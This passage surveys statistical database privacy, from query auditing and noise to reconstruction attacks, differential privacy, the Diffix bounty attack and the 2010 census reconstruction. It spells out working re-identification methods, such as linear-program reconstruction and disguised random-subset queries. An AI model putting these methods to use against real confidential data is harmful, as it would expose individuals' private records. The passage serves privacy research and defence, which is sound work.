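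Suppose ten salary bands are equally likely at the start, so each has a probability of 10 percent. With λ = 0.2, the probability a user assigns to each band must stay between 8 and 12.5 percent after the queries are answered. The definition also allows a small chance that an attacker will break this limit during a fixed number of queries, because otherwise no auditor could answer much about data whose values lie within a fixed range.

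They built a simulatable auditor for sums that meets this definition. Before answering, it generates many random sets of values that fit the earlier answers and computes the new answer for each. If too many of these answers would push some probability outside the limits, it refuses. It never uses the real data to decide, so a user who assumes the same distribution could make the same calculation.

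The protection depends on the assumed distribution. If each of the 100 patients independently had a 50 percent chance of the illness, the probability that all 100 have the same diagnosis would be about one in 10³⁰, and an auditor could reasonably ignore it. But if the query covers a ward that treats only this illness, the auditor will still answer, and the answer of 100 reveals every diagnosis. An attacker who knows more about the ward than the auditor does can look for such groups. Generating the random sets also takes far more computation than checking a matrix.

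### How many queries an auditor must refuse

*Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) extended simulatable auditing to mixtures of maximum and minimum queries, under both the exact and the probabilistic definitions of disclosure. It also found that an auditor of sum queries that protects only against exact disclosure would refuse few queries on large databases.

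An auditor that tracks queries in a matrix, as Audit Expert does, can answer more of them when the database is larger. A hospital with 100 employees can release at most 99 salary totals that users could not have computed from earlier ones, since 100 independent equations would determine every salary. If users ask about random groups, almost every total is independent of those before it, so after about 99 queries the auditor has to refuse nearly everything new. A database of a million people could answer close to a million such queries. The favorable result therefore holds when users ask few questions relative to a large number of records. It does not cover partial disclosure, which would require an auditor to refuse more queries.

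An auditor can keep track of what refusals reveal instead of making them uninformative. Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, proposed an auditor that works out everything a user can infer from each refusal and uses this, along with the earlier answers, to judge later queries. It handles mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations by solving convex optimization problems, which computers can do efficiently.

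In Nissim's example with values from 0 to 100, an auditor that keeps track of its refusals would record that d₁ + d₂ is either at most 1 or at least 199. It could then detect that an answer of 50 for d₂ + d₃ would be harmful. But recording a refusal does not help if the refusal reveals all the values, as it does with the three values that add up to 15. Before responding, the auditor has to check what either an answer or a refusal would reveal.

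### One log per user, or one for everyone

These guarantees apply only to the queries in the log. In the systems that Adam and Wortmann describe, each user has a separate log, so collusion defeats auditing just as it defeats the overlap rule. If one user asks for the New York total and a friend asks for the computer science total, each log contains a single harmless row. Adam and Wortmann see no feasible way to account for this, so they doubt that auditing can work in practice.

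A shared log prevents this by treating all users as one person, but they must then share the 99 independent totals that the hospital can release. The chain of pairs, from employees 1 and 2 up to 99 and 100, uses up all of them. From then on, the auditor can answer only queries that cover equal numbers of odd-numbered and even-numbered employees, because any other total would be the hundredth independent equation. Only about 8 percent of possible groups meet this condition. A limit of nine queries per user would not stop users from exhausting the totals, since 11 users could together ask for all 99.

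A user can deliberately block a particular statistic with one query. If a user asks for the total salary of the hospital's men and its pharmacist, as in the tracker attack, the auditor must refuse the total for men from then on. Honest users can also block each other's queries by accident.

A shared log also lets users learn about each other's queries. A researcher whose first query, for the men's total, is refused can infer that someone else has already asked a closely related question. The refusal discloses no salary, because it depends only on answers that would be safe even if all users pooled them. Still, researchers may want to keep what they are studying from competitors.

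Chin and Ozsoyoglu had proposed a compromise in 1981, as part of a larger design for statistical databases. Their system would keep a separate record of what each group of users had learned from earlier queries and what it already knew from elsewhere. A hospital could have one log for each research team, so one team's queries would not restrict another's. But the administrator would have to guess which people might share answers, and two teams that cooperated could still combine their totals. Adam and Wortmann knew of no complete working version of the design.

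## Adding noise to answers, and the reconstruction results of 2003 to 2008

A database can answer every query with a small error instead of refusing some queries. The hospital could then release both the salary total for its men and the total for its men plus its pharmacist, because the difference between the two inexact totals would be mostly error. The difficulty is choosing how large to make the errors. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved that errors below a certain size allow reconstruction, which means recovering most of the hidden data from many individually harmless answers. Researchers had previously mostly studied how well noise protects a single statistic.

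### Rounding

Adam and Wortmann describe three ways to round a count to a multiple of some base. Suppose the base is 5 and the true count is 57. Systematic rounding always gives the nearest multiple, 55. Random rounding gives 55 with 60 percent probability and 60 with 40 percent probability, so the answer is correct on average. Controlled rounding is meant for tables. When it changes one cell, it changes three others by the same amount to keep the row and column totals correct.

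Systematic rounding fails if users can add dummy records, a trick that Denning mentions. Suppose counts are rounded to the nearest 5, and a user adds one fictitious patient to the group. If the answer rises from 55 to 60, the original count must have been 57.

Random rounding can occasionally reveal every count in a row of a table. Suppose a row has four cells with one patient in each. The system might round all four cells up to 5 and the row's total of 4 down to 0. Readers then know that every cell has at least one patient and that the row has at most four, so each cell must have exactly one. The chance of this is only 1 in 3,125, but a large publication can contain thousands of such rows. Adam and Wortmann did not consider rounding effective by itself, but they thought it might help when combined with other methods.

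### Answers from a random sample

Denning's random sample queries leave the values unchanged but make it uncertain which records a statistic uses. The system keeps each record that meets the query's condition with probability p, and computes the statistic from the records it kept. To choose them, it turns the wording of the query into a pattern that fixes, say, three of eight binary digits. Each record has its own random-looking string of eight digits, and the system drops the records whose string matches the pattern. About one in eight matches, so p is 0.875.

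Two queries with almost identical query sets get unrelated patterns and therefore different samples. This is what defeats the tracker attack. For a count of n records, the typical relative error is

√((1 − p)/(pn)).

With p = 0.9375, this is 1 percent for a count of 667, which most researchers could accept. But suppose someone repeats the attack on the hospital's pharmacist and already knows that the hospital has 100 employees. The number they want is 1, but the combined error in the two remaining counts, of 46 and 55 people, has a standard deviation of about 2.6. Denning tried 50 random tracker attacks on each of three simulated databases with the same p. On average, the estimated frequency of the target's description was off by 222 percent with 100 records and by 759 percent with 1,000.

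The method still needs a minimum group size. If p is high, the sample from a very small group will often include everyone in it, and the answer will be exact.

### Averaging, and the same noise for the same query

If a system draws new noise for every answer, a user can repeat the query and average the answers. The mean of m independent answers has a standard deviation of σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of one answer. With σ = 10, a single noisy count reveals almost nothing about one person. The standard deviation of the mean falls to 0.5 after 400 answers and to 0.25 after 1,600. At that point, rounding the mean to the nearest whole number gives the true count about 95 percent of the time.

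The usual remedy is to add the same noise each time a query is repeated, so that repeating it reveals nothing new. Denning's sampling does this automatically, because the same wording always produces the same pattern and therefore the same sample.

Users can get around this by rephrasing the query. "Men aged 50 or over" describes the same people as "everyone except women and those under 50". A user can also add an empty group, as in "men aged 50 or over, or pregnant men". Each wording produces a new sample and an independent error. The system could try to translate every query into a standard form first, but Denning notes that this is computationally intractable.

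Denning calculated how many rephrasings a user would need to pin down a count to within one record, with 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.5, the number is over 450 for a group of 30 and over 1,500 for a group of 100. With p = 0.9375, about 100 are enough for a group of 100. She estimated that finding one person's value to within 10 percent would take over 85,000, even with p = 0.9375, in a database of 20,000 records with a tracker that covers half of them. She thought this was enough to stop someone typing queries by hand, but not someone using a computer to generate them.

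A system can stop users from getting new answers by rephrasing a query if it derives the noise from the records in the query set instead of the wording, so that every description of the same group gets the same answer. But users can still split the group into parts. The number of women is the number of pregnant women plus the number of other women, and also the number of women under 20 plus the number aged 20 or over. Each split gives a new estimate. If the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the sum of two answers has a standard deviation of about 14, so the user needs 800 different splits, or 1,600 queries, to reach the precision that 400 repetitions gave before. Denning suggested threat monitoring to catch this, which would bring back the problems of auditing.

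Adam and Wortmann describe a different defense that Beck proposed in 1980. The noise is a sum of several parts that change at different rates. One part changes with every answer, another only after several answers, and others less often. Averaging soon removes the fastest-changing part but not the slower ones. With the recommended settings, each extra part triples the number of queries an attacker needs but adds only a fixed amount to the variance of the answers. With four parts, an attacker needs 81 queries, compared with 12 under random sampling that gives researchers equally precise answers.

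### The comparison of 1989

For databases that change while people use them, Adam and Wortmann rated perturbation more suitable than restriction. They considered Beck's method more secure than Denning's for counts, and rated a 1965 method by Warner above both. Warner designed it for surveys on sensitive subjects such as drug addiction. In a database, it flips each person's yes-or-no value once, with a fixed probability. The system then answers from the flipped values and corrects for the average effect of the flips. Repeating a query does not help an attacker, because the noise is in the stored data.

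Noise also causes problems for honest users. Under Denning's and Beck's methods, two equivalent queries can get different answers, and a corrected count can be negative. Adam and Wortmann agreed with the statistician Dalenius that researchers should give up on ruling out every disclosure, and settled for methods that require many queries to get a precise estimate.

This standard measures how many estimates of the same quantity an attacker has to average. It does not cover an attacker who asks about thousands of different groups and combines the answers to solve for every record at once.

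### Why accurate answers to every subset reveal the data

Dinur and Nissim model a database as n bits, d₁ to dₙ. In a hospital database, dᵢ could be 1 if patient i has a certain illness and 0 otherwise. A query names a subset of the patients, and its true answer is the number of ones in that subset. The system may change each answer by at most E, and the errors can be random, fixed, or chosen to mislead.

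Suppose an attacker has the answers for all 2ⁿ subsets. The attacker looks for a candidate database, meaning any string of n bits whose count for every subset is within E of the system's answer. The real database meets this condition, so at least one candidate exists. By the theorem, every candidate differs from the real database in at most 4E places.

To prove it, let A be the set of patients who are ill in the candidate but healthy in reality. The attacker has the answer for every subset, including A. The true count for A is 0, so the system's answer is at most E. The candidate's count for A is the size of A, and it is within E of that answer, so A has at most 2E members.

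Let B be the set of patients who are healthy in the candidate but ill in reality. The true count for B is its size, so the system's answer is at least B's size minus E. The candidate's count for B is 0, so the answer is at most E. B therefore also has at most 2E members, and the candidate is wrong about at most 4E patients.

With n = 1,000 and E = 10, the attacker gets at least 960 patients right. A candidate with 41 mistakes must have at least 21 in the same direction. If it wrongly lists 21 healthy patients as ill, the system's answer for those 21 is at most 10. The candidate's count of 21 is more than 10 away from that answer, so the attacker rejects the candidate. The attacker doesn't need to know who these 21 are, because the search checks every subset.

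Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues point out in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020) that answers with an error of 5 percent of n still reveal 80 percent of the bits. How much an attacker learns depends on how common the illness is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients have it, the system can answer 0 to every query and never be off by more than 10. The attacker then gets 990 patients right by guessing that everyone is healthy, but learns nothing about who is ill.

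Nobody could carry out this attack on 1,000 patients, since it takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, answers. But the theorem also applies to data that an agency publishes once. Researchers often ask for a "noisy table" from which they could closely approximate any statistic they later think of. Dwork and colleagues explain in their survey that such a table cannot protect privacy, because anyone who has it can compute all 2ⁿ answers without submitting a query.

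### A practical attack with random subsets

Dinur and Nissim's main result is an attack that a computer can carry out. The attacker asks about random subsets of the patients, and each patient has a one-half chance of being in any given subset. For n patients, the number of queries is proportional to n(log n)², which is about 100,000 for 1,000 patients, ignoring the constant factor.

The attacker then replaces the unknown bits with numbers x₁ to xₙ, which may take any value between 0 and 1. If the answer for a subset q is a, those numbers must satisfy

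a − E ≤ Σ xᵢ ≤ a + E,

where the sum covers the patients in q. Linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many such inequalities at once, finds suitable numbers without trying every combination. The attacker rounds each one to 0 or 1.

A rough calculation shows why random subsets are enough. Suppose a candidate is wrong about B patients. A random subset contains about half of them. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, but the candidate's count still typically differs from the true count by at least about √B/2. A candidate is ruled out if this difference exceeds 2E for any query, so B can't be much larger than 16E² for any candidate that remains.

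For 1,000 patients and E = 1, this leaves about 16 mistakes. For E = 10, the limit would be 1,600, which is more than the number of patients, so it guarantees nothing. In a database of a million people, E = 50 allows about 40,000 mistakes, or 4 percent. The attack works when E is well below √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 people and 1,000 for a million.

More queries let the attacker overcome somewhat larger errors. According to Dwork and colleagues' survey, an attacker with unlimited computing time and answers to m random subsets can tolerate errors up to about √(n log(m/n)). This limit is proportional to √n when m is a fixed multiple of n, and to n when m is close to 2ⁿ, as in the attack that uses every subset.

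In practice, an attack can succeed with a modest number of queries. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) simulated a noisy system with 100 records and attacked it with a related linear program. Average accuracy passed 95 percent at 1,150 queries and 99 percent at 2,050.

The same approach defeats noise that depends on the query set, because the attacker never needs two answers about the same group. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are ill and a system uses Denning's sampling with p = 0.9375. A random subset then contains about 250 ill patients, and the system's count of them is off by about 4. With 4,000 such counts, or four per patient, an ordinary regression would estimate each patient's bit with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Rounding the estimates to 0 or 1 would then give the right diagnosis for nearly everyone.

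### How much noise is enough

Dinur and Nissim also showed that their bound is nearly the best possible. They described systems that preserve privacy, under their definition, with errors of about √n times a logarithmic factor.

Warner's method helps show why errors of this size can help. Suppose a hospital flips each of 10,000 patients' bits with probability one quarter, stores the results, and answers queries only from them. After correction for the flips, the estimated number of ill patients has a standard deviation of about 0.87√n, or 87. If 3,000 patients are ill, that is an error of about 3 percent. An attacker who reconstructs every stored bit still has the wrong value for about a quarter of the patients.

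But errors of √n do not guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that picks half the records at random, answers every query from those, and doubles the result. Its errors are roughly √n, and no attacker can recover the bits of people whose records it left out, but it may expose everyone in the chosen half. Dinur and Nissim's result therefore gives a minimum amount of noise, but an administrator who adds that much still has to show that individuals are safe.

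### Systems that sometimes answer wildly

Dinur and Nissim's attack requires every answer to be within E of the truth. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, showed that an administrator cannot prevent reconstruction by giving nonsense answers to some queries if the share of nonsense is below about 23.9 percent and the other errors are well below √n.

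The queries are weighted sums, in which each person's bit is multiplied by a random weight drawn from a normal distribution. The number of queries is a fixed multiple of n. The attacker uses a linear program to find the candidate with the smallest total distance from all the answers, because some answers are nonsense and a candidate can't be expected to fit every one.

The 23.9 percent figure comes from the normal distribution. For any wrong candidate, the gaps between its predictions and the true answers behave like draws from that distribution. To make the wrong candidate look better than the truth, the system would change the answers where the gaps are largest. This works only if those gaps, ignoring signs, make up more than half of the total, and the largest 23.9 percent add up to half.

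This limit applies to a system that chooses its false answers with full knowledge of the queries and the data. If the system chooses which queries to answer falsely without using the weights, the attack still works when nearly half of the answers are false. If the false answers are also equally likely to be too high or too low, the attack works when almost all of the answers are false, provided a small fixed share remains accurate.

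With unlimited computing time, an attacker needs only slightly more than half of the answers to be accurate, even if the rest are chosen to deceive. *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008) shows why exactly half is not enough. It describes a system that answers half the queries from the real data and the other half from a copy with every bit reversed, so the attacker can't tell which copy is real. *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2021) likewise notes that no attack can reliably reconstruct the data when half or fewer of the answers are accurate. But Dwork, McSherry and Talwar prove that if a quarter of the answers are accurate, the attacker can still narrow the database down to at most four candidates, one of which is nearly correct.

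### One query per record

Dwork and Yekhanin reduced the number of queries to n, without using randomness. An example with four patients, of whom numbers 1, 3 and 4 are ill, illustrates the idea.

| Query | Patients | True count | Answer with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| q₂ | 1, 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| q₃ | 1, 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| q₄ | 1, 4 | 2 | 2.2 |

The attacker combines all four answers to estimate each bit:

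d₁ = (q₂ + q₃ + q₄ − q₁)/2 = 0.95

d₂ = (q₁ + q₃ − q₂ − q₄)/2 = 0.35

d₃ = (q₁ + q₂ − q₃ − q₄)/2 = 0.85

d₄ = (q₁ + q₄ − q₂ − q₃)/2 = 1.25

Rounding gives 1, 0, 1 and 1, which is correct. For larger databases, the attacker uses a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of plus and minus ones that provides the same kind of balanced groups. Each estimate then combines all n answers, giving equal weight to each except the total for everyone, and much of the noise cancels. If the errors are well below √n, the attacker again gets only a small share of the bits wrong. For example, if every answer in a database of about a million people is within 50 of the truth, the attack gets at most about 4 percent of the bits wrong.

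The calculation takes about n log n steps, while the worst-case time for Dinur and Nissim's linear program grows faster than n⁵. The new attack also always succeeds, whereas an attack using random subsets has a tiny chance of failing.

A second attack by Dwork and Yekhanin finds one person's bit even if almost half the answers are wild, and the number of queries it needs does not depend on the size of the database. A query that gives a large weight to the target and none to anyone else would reveal the bit, but its answer might be wild. So the attacker asks a series of other queries with random-looking weights, chosen so that the true answers, when divided by a certain prime, leave remainders that follow a quadratic curve. If more than half of the answers are nearly right, only curves very close to the true one can fit them, and the attacker can use any of these to work out what an accurate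 answer to the original query would have been.

However, the attack works only if the accurate answers are very close to the truth. If 60 percent of the answers are accurate, the attack takes about 2,000 queries with weights of up to about 2,000, and the accurate answers must be within 13 of the truth. The database operator could prevent the attack by flipping the target's bit once and then answering exactly, because the flip can change an answer by as much as the largest weight. Dwork and Yekhanin call this the weakest aspect of the result.

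### What the attacks assume

Dinur and Nissim's theorems depend on six conditions, some of which later work relaxed.

1. The secret consists of one bit per record, and the attacker already knows enough about everyone to tell the records apart. Cohen and colleagues explain that the attacks also work when the secrets are larger numbers, such as ages, though many of the results may then be off by one.

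2. The attacker can choose the groups freely, or at least get answers about a sufficiently varied collection of them. This does not require names, since conditions on age, job or address can define the groups. Ordinary tables that count combinations of a few attributes can also be enough if they contain somewhat more counts than there are records. Counts of people in separate age bands are not varied enough, and a system can protect those with much less noise.

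3. Each true answer is a sum over the records in the group. The attacker can therefore calculate what any candidate database would have answered and compare this with what the system said.

4. The errors have a known limit. For the practical attack, this limit must be well below √n. For the attack that uses every subset, it can be a small fraction of n.

5. The data stay the same throughout. If patients join, leave or recover between queries, the answers no longer describe a single string of bits.

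6. The system answers enough queries, and the attacker gets all the answers. The practical attacks need at least about one query per record. With fewer statistics, many different databases may fit the same answers, as *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out.

The theorems hold for every possible string of bits, so the attacker does not rely on knowing how common the illness is or which patients are likely to have it. The attacker can also fix all the queries before seeing any answers, so colluding users can divide the queries among themselves.

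Limiting queries gives an administrator the most flexibility. Dinur and Nissim showed that if an attacker has time for only T steps of computation, and so for at most T queries, errors of about √T can preserve privacy. For a database of a million people and 10,000 queries, that is an error of about 100, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the million people are a random sample of a larger population, sampling alone can shift a count by about 500, so researchers would hardly notice the added noise. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim (2004) argued that as databases grow, it becomes realistic to keep the number of queries well below the number of records. Work on this limited-query case led to differential privacy.

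## Differential privacy and the reconstruction of published statistics, 2004 to 2026

Dwork and Nissim's 2004 system allows T queries, where T is well below the number of records. To answer a query, the system counts the matching records, tosses R fair coins, and adds the number of heads minus R/2 to the count. The administrator makes R a large multiple of T, so the typical error grows with √T.

They measured privacy by how much a database's answers change an attacker's odds. For example, a 38 percent chance that patient 400 has an illness corresponds to odds of 38 to 62. Their definition requires that T answers have only a negligible probability of shifting the logarithm of such odds by more than a small fixed amount, even if the attacker already knows every other record.

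The noise can grow with √T instead of T because the effects of individual answers partly cancel. In the proof, a single answer shifts the log-odds by at most about 1/√R, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the shifts go in both directions and average only about 1/R. Over T answers they add up to roughly √(T/R) + T/R, which is small when R is much larger than T.

This result is mainly of theoretical interest. The formula for R contains the sixth power of log n, which for a million people multiplies the noise by more than 2,000. The proof also assumes that the records are statistically independent. Dwork and Nissim set aside the question of how an administrator would enforce the limit on queries.

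### A guarantee about one record

Two years later, Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, gave a definition that makes no assumption about where the data come from or what the attacker knows. Dwork named it differential privacy the same year. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

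Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Suppose an attacker knows every record except one patient's and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this patient is ill. With ε = 0.1, no output can raise that estimate above 52.5 percent. With ε = 1 the limit is 73 percent, and with ε = 5 it is 99.3 percent.

Exact answers and systematic rounding can't meet this condition, because it requires the output to be random for every database. If one more patient changes a rounded count from 55 to 60, the probability of the output 60 goes from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows.

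Someone who has only the output can average it, plot it, run a linear program on it or do any other calculation with it without weakening the inequality that guarantees privacy. Certified unlearning, a later method for removing training data from AI models, uses a similar inequality to compare a model after the data is deleted with one trained without that data.

### Noise that matches the largest possible change

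To meet the definition, the administrator first works out the sensitivity of a query, Δ, which is the most that one record can change its answer. For a count, Δ = 1. The system then adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at x is

exp(−|x|/b) / (2b), with b = Δ/ε.

The scale is b, and the standard deviation is about 1.41b. If the true answer is c, the probability density of the response a is proportional to exp(−|a − c|/b). Changing one record moves c by at most Δ, so the density changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/b), which is exp(ε).

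With ε = 0.1, a count gets noise of scale 10, so the published figure is within 30 of the true count about 95 percent of the time. Noise of that size makes a count of 57 nearly worthless but hardly affects a count of 57,000.

Salary totals need much more noise, because one person can change a total by a whole salary. Suppose the hospital from the tracker attack caps salaries at $200,000 in its calculations and releases two totals, one for the men and one for the men plus the pharmacist, with ε = 0.5 each. The noise in each total has a scale of $400,000 and a standard deviation of about $566,000. When the attacker subtracts one total from the other, the error has a standard deviation of $800,000, more than ten times the pharmacist's $72,000 salary. But the men's total is only $2.7 million, so an honest researcher's answer is typically off by about a fifth. In a hospital chain a thousand times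 larger, the same noise would be about 0.02 percent of the total.

### Spending a privacy budget

Composition is how leakage from separate answers adds up. If one answer has parameter ε₁ and another ε₂, the probability of seeing both changes by a factor of at most exp(ε₁) · exp(ε₂), so the pair has parameter ε₁ + ε₂. This still holds if the user chooses the second query after seeing the first answer. An administrator can therefore set a privacy budget, the total leakage allowed over all answers, and subtract each answer's parameter from it.

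If the privacy budget is 1 and researchers want 1,000 counts, each count gets ε = 0.001, so its noise has a scale of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,400. In a database of a million people, a count of 300,000 would typically be off by about half a percent, but in a town of 5,000, most counts would be useless.

Basic composition assumes that every answer leaks as much as it possibly can, and always in the same direction. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, used the partial cancellation that had already appeared in the proof of 2004. They showed that k answers with parameter ε₀ each have a total of

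ε = ε₀ √(2k ln(1/δ)) + k ε₀ (exp(ε₀) − 1),

if the definition allows a small extra probability δ, added to the right-hand side of its inequality. This δ has to be far below 1/n. A system that published one randomly chosen person's entire record would satisfy the relaxed definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

The table gives the scale of the noise on each count for a total budget of 1.

| Number of counts | Basic composition | Advanced composition, δ = 10⁻⁹ |
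|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 208 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,084 |

For 1,000 counts, the advanced theorem cuts the noise to about a fifth of what the basic rule requires. For ten counts it requires more noise, so an administrator would use the basic rule.

When the budget runs out, the system has to stop answering. These refusals are simulatable if the amount of budget each query uses depends only on the query. But the budget raises the same dilemma as the shared audit log, because the guarantee covers colluding users only if they share one budget. Ten users with a budget of 1 each have a combined budget of 10.

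The inequality also extends to groups. If k records are changed one at a time, each change multiplies the probability by at most exp(ε), so a group of k people has a guarantee with parameter kε. With ε = 0.1, the parameter for a family of five is 0.5, which still limits the factor to 1.65. For a hundred people the factor is about 22,000, which gives the group almost no protection. The guarantee has to weaken as groups grow, because a useful statistic must differ between a town where a hundred people are ill and one where nobody is.

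### Terry Gross's height

In 1977 Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, showed that no useful database can meet this standard. Their example is Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose her exact height is secret, but someone knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little if they don't know the average. If they learn it from a database, they can calculate her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

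In the general argument, the published statistic serves as a key. Let w be a number that people learn from the release and could not have predicted, and let y be a secret about some person. Suppose the attacker has been told only the sum y + w, which reveals almost nothing about y until the release lets the attacker subtract w. A release with no such w would teach people nothing they could not have predicted, so it would be useless. Dwork and Naor extend the argument to noisy answers by deriving the key from the part of the information that every reader can recover.

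Such a convenient hint will rarely exist, and the theorem does not mean that ordinary releases usually expose people. It matters because it shows what a guarantee can cover. Differential privacy limits only how much a person's own record can change the published result, so it cannot protect Gross's height from this subtraction or protect the smoker's premiums.

The distinction is harder to defend when records are linked. If a contagious illness usually infects a whole household of five, the other four records are evidence about the fifth person even after that person's record is removed. Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011) made this kind of objection in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. Group privacy gives the household a guarantee of 5ε, but an administrator has to know which records belong together to choose ε accordingly.

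### An attack on a commercial system

Diffix, a product of the company Aircloak, was meant to provide an unlimited number of accurate answers from confidential data, which these results had ruled out. It sat between the analyst and the database and added normally distributed noise to each count. The noise depended on the wording of the query and the records it covered, and each further condition added another layer. Diffix also suppressed small counts, banned "or", and restricted arithmetic in queries so that users could not average out the noise by rephrasing. According to Aircloak, the French data protection authority had found that Diffix met the European legal standard for anonymity.

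From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* describes the entry by Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim, who chose a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They assumed that an attacker knows the clients' identification numbers and wants to learn which loans have a certain status.

Their main difficulty was querying random groups of clients. Listing a group's members by name would take many conditions, and Diffix would add noise for each one. They instead multiplied each client's number by a prime, raised the product to a power such as 0.7, and selected clients by one digit of the result. This condition is short, and the subset it selects is close to random. They produced 3,500 queries by varying the prime, power, digit and divisor.

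For these queries, the noise had a standard deviation of 4. The linear program reconstructed all four ranges of clients tested, with 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans, without error. This fits the theory, since the standard deviation was well below the square roots of those numbers, which are between about 8.5 and 12. It also shows the effect of an unlimited privacy budget. With Laplace noise of the same standard deviation, each answer would have had a privacy loss of about 0.35, and 3,500 answers would have had a total loss of over 1,200 by basic composition.

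The attacker must know the client numbers, but this is perhaps a small limitation. In a simulation, Cohen and Nissim used the same method to identify 11 of the 12 numbers in use among 100 possible ones, with no false identifications. More noise would have protected Diffix better. In simulations with 100 records and 2,550 queries, the attack's average accuracy fell below 95 percent once the noise's standard deviation reached 7.

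Aircloak confirmed that the attack achieved the best possible score. It replied publicly that only two teams had succeeded and that it had fixed both problems, adding restrictions to the query language to block Cohen and Nissim's attack. Cohen and Nissim had not examined those restrictions when they wrote. Such restrictions may block one way of describing random groups, but an attacker who finds another way can repeat the attack unless the restrictions also limit the number or accuracy of the answers.

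### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about the 308.7 million people it counted in 2010. Many were for single census blocks, which can have just one resident. Before making the tables, the Bureau swapped some households with similar ones elsewhere, but it relied largely on aggregation to protect everyone else.

An invented census block with three residents shows why that can fail. One table lists a man aged 30 to 34, a woman aged 30 to 34, and a woman aged 70 to 74. Another lists two White residents under 65 and one Asian resident over 65. Only one set of records fits both tables, so anyone can work out, without seeing the census forms, that the older woman is the Asian resident.

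The Bureau's researchers did the same for the whole country and compared the result with the confidential records. In the figures they first reported, 46 percent of the reconstructed records matched a real one on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. That share rose to 71 percent if age could be off by a year. The researchers correctly identified 52 million people, or 17 percent of the population, by linking the reconstructed records to commercial lists of names and addresses. When they used the Bureau's own names and ages instead, as a stand-in for a perfect commercial list, the number rose to 179 million.

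Abowd and colleagues (2025) gave newer figures in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, using only 34 of the 180 sets of tables. In 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables, so an attacker can be sure that the reconstructed records match those the Bureau used. These blocks are mostly small, since together they hold less than a third of the population. Within them, an attacker could infer, with 95 percent accuracy, the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who do not have the most common combination on their block.

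### Guesswork and multiple solutions

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper compared the first results to a clinical trial without a control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they filled simulated blocks with random people. About 52.6 percent of these had the same age and sex as someone on the block. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8 percent of the time. Together, the two guesses would fully match about 40.9 percent of people, not far below the Bureau's 46 percent.

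This is a strong objection to the 46 percent figure, because on a large block almost any plausible person will match somebody. It does not apply to the 3.4 million figure, which Abowd and colleagues designed with such baselines in mind. Those people all differ from the most common type on their block, so the guess that Ruggles and Van Riper used would be wrong for all of them. They are only about 1 percent of the population, but they are the people about whom a reconstruction reveals something that a neighbor's guess would not.

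Krish Muralidhar raised a different problem in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022). Many sets of records may fit the same tables, and the Bureau had tested only one. If the second table for the invented block gave only totals by race, any of the three residents could be the Asian one, and a solver would pick one arbitrarily. Abowd and colleagues found that blocks housing 97 million people have only one solution, so the objection doesn't apply to those blocks. It still has some force for the remaining blocks, although most details there may be the same in every solution.

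Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer also argued in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023) that accurate statistics do not automatically allow reconstruction. They held that older methods can prevent it if an agency uses them properly, and that the size of the areas for which it releases exact counts matters more than the choice of method. They warned against treating a reconstructed record as an identified person. For example, a record of a White woman in her thirties has no name attached, and several such women may live on the same block.

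Simson Garfinkel, who had worked on the 2020 system at the Bureau, replied that the older methods were not a realistic option for that census. Abowd and colleagues tested some of them. Heavier swapping that kept the statistics about as accurate did not stop the attack, while enough suppression to hinder it made the data unusable for drawing voting districts. Both sides nonetheless agree that exact counts for very small areas are the main source of the danger, and that an agency that doesn't have to publish them has easier ways to protect people.

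### The 2020 system and the ban of 2026

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, with a budget of 19.61 for the redistricting data, of which 17.14 was for data on people and the rest for data on housing. At 17.14, the factor in the definition is about 28 million, so the formal guarantee alone would allow an attacker to go from a one-in-a-million suspicion to near certainty. The case for the system therefore also depends on tests, and Abowd and colleagues report that it withstands reconstruction-based attacks. The budget is a worst-case limit over all the tables together, and the Bureau divided it among many of them.

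Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) recounts that, before the data came out, early tests alarmed many users and Alabama sued to block the method. The case was eventually dropped, and states used the noisy data to draw their voting districts. The Bureau had added no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress. In 2025, America First Legal, a group co-founded by the presidential adviser Stephen Miller, filed another suit. A court ruled that it came too late, and the refiled case concerns a different statistical technique.

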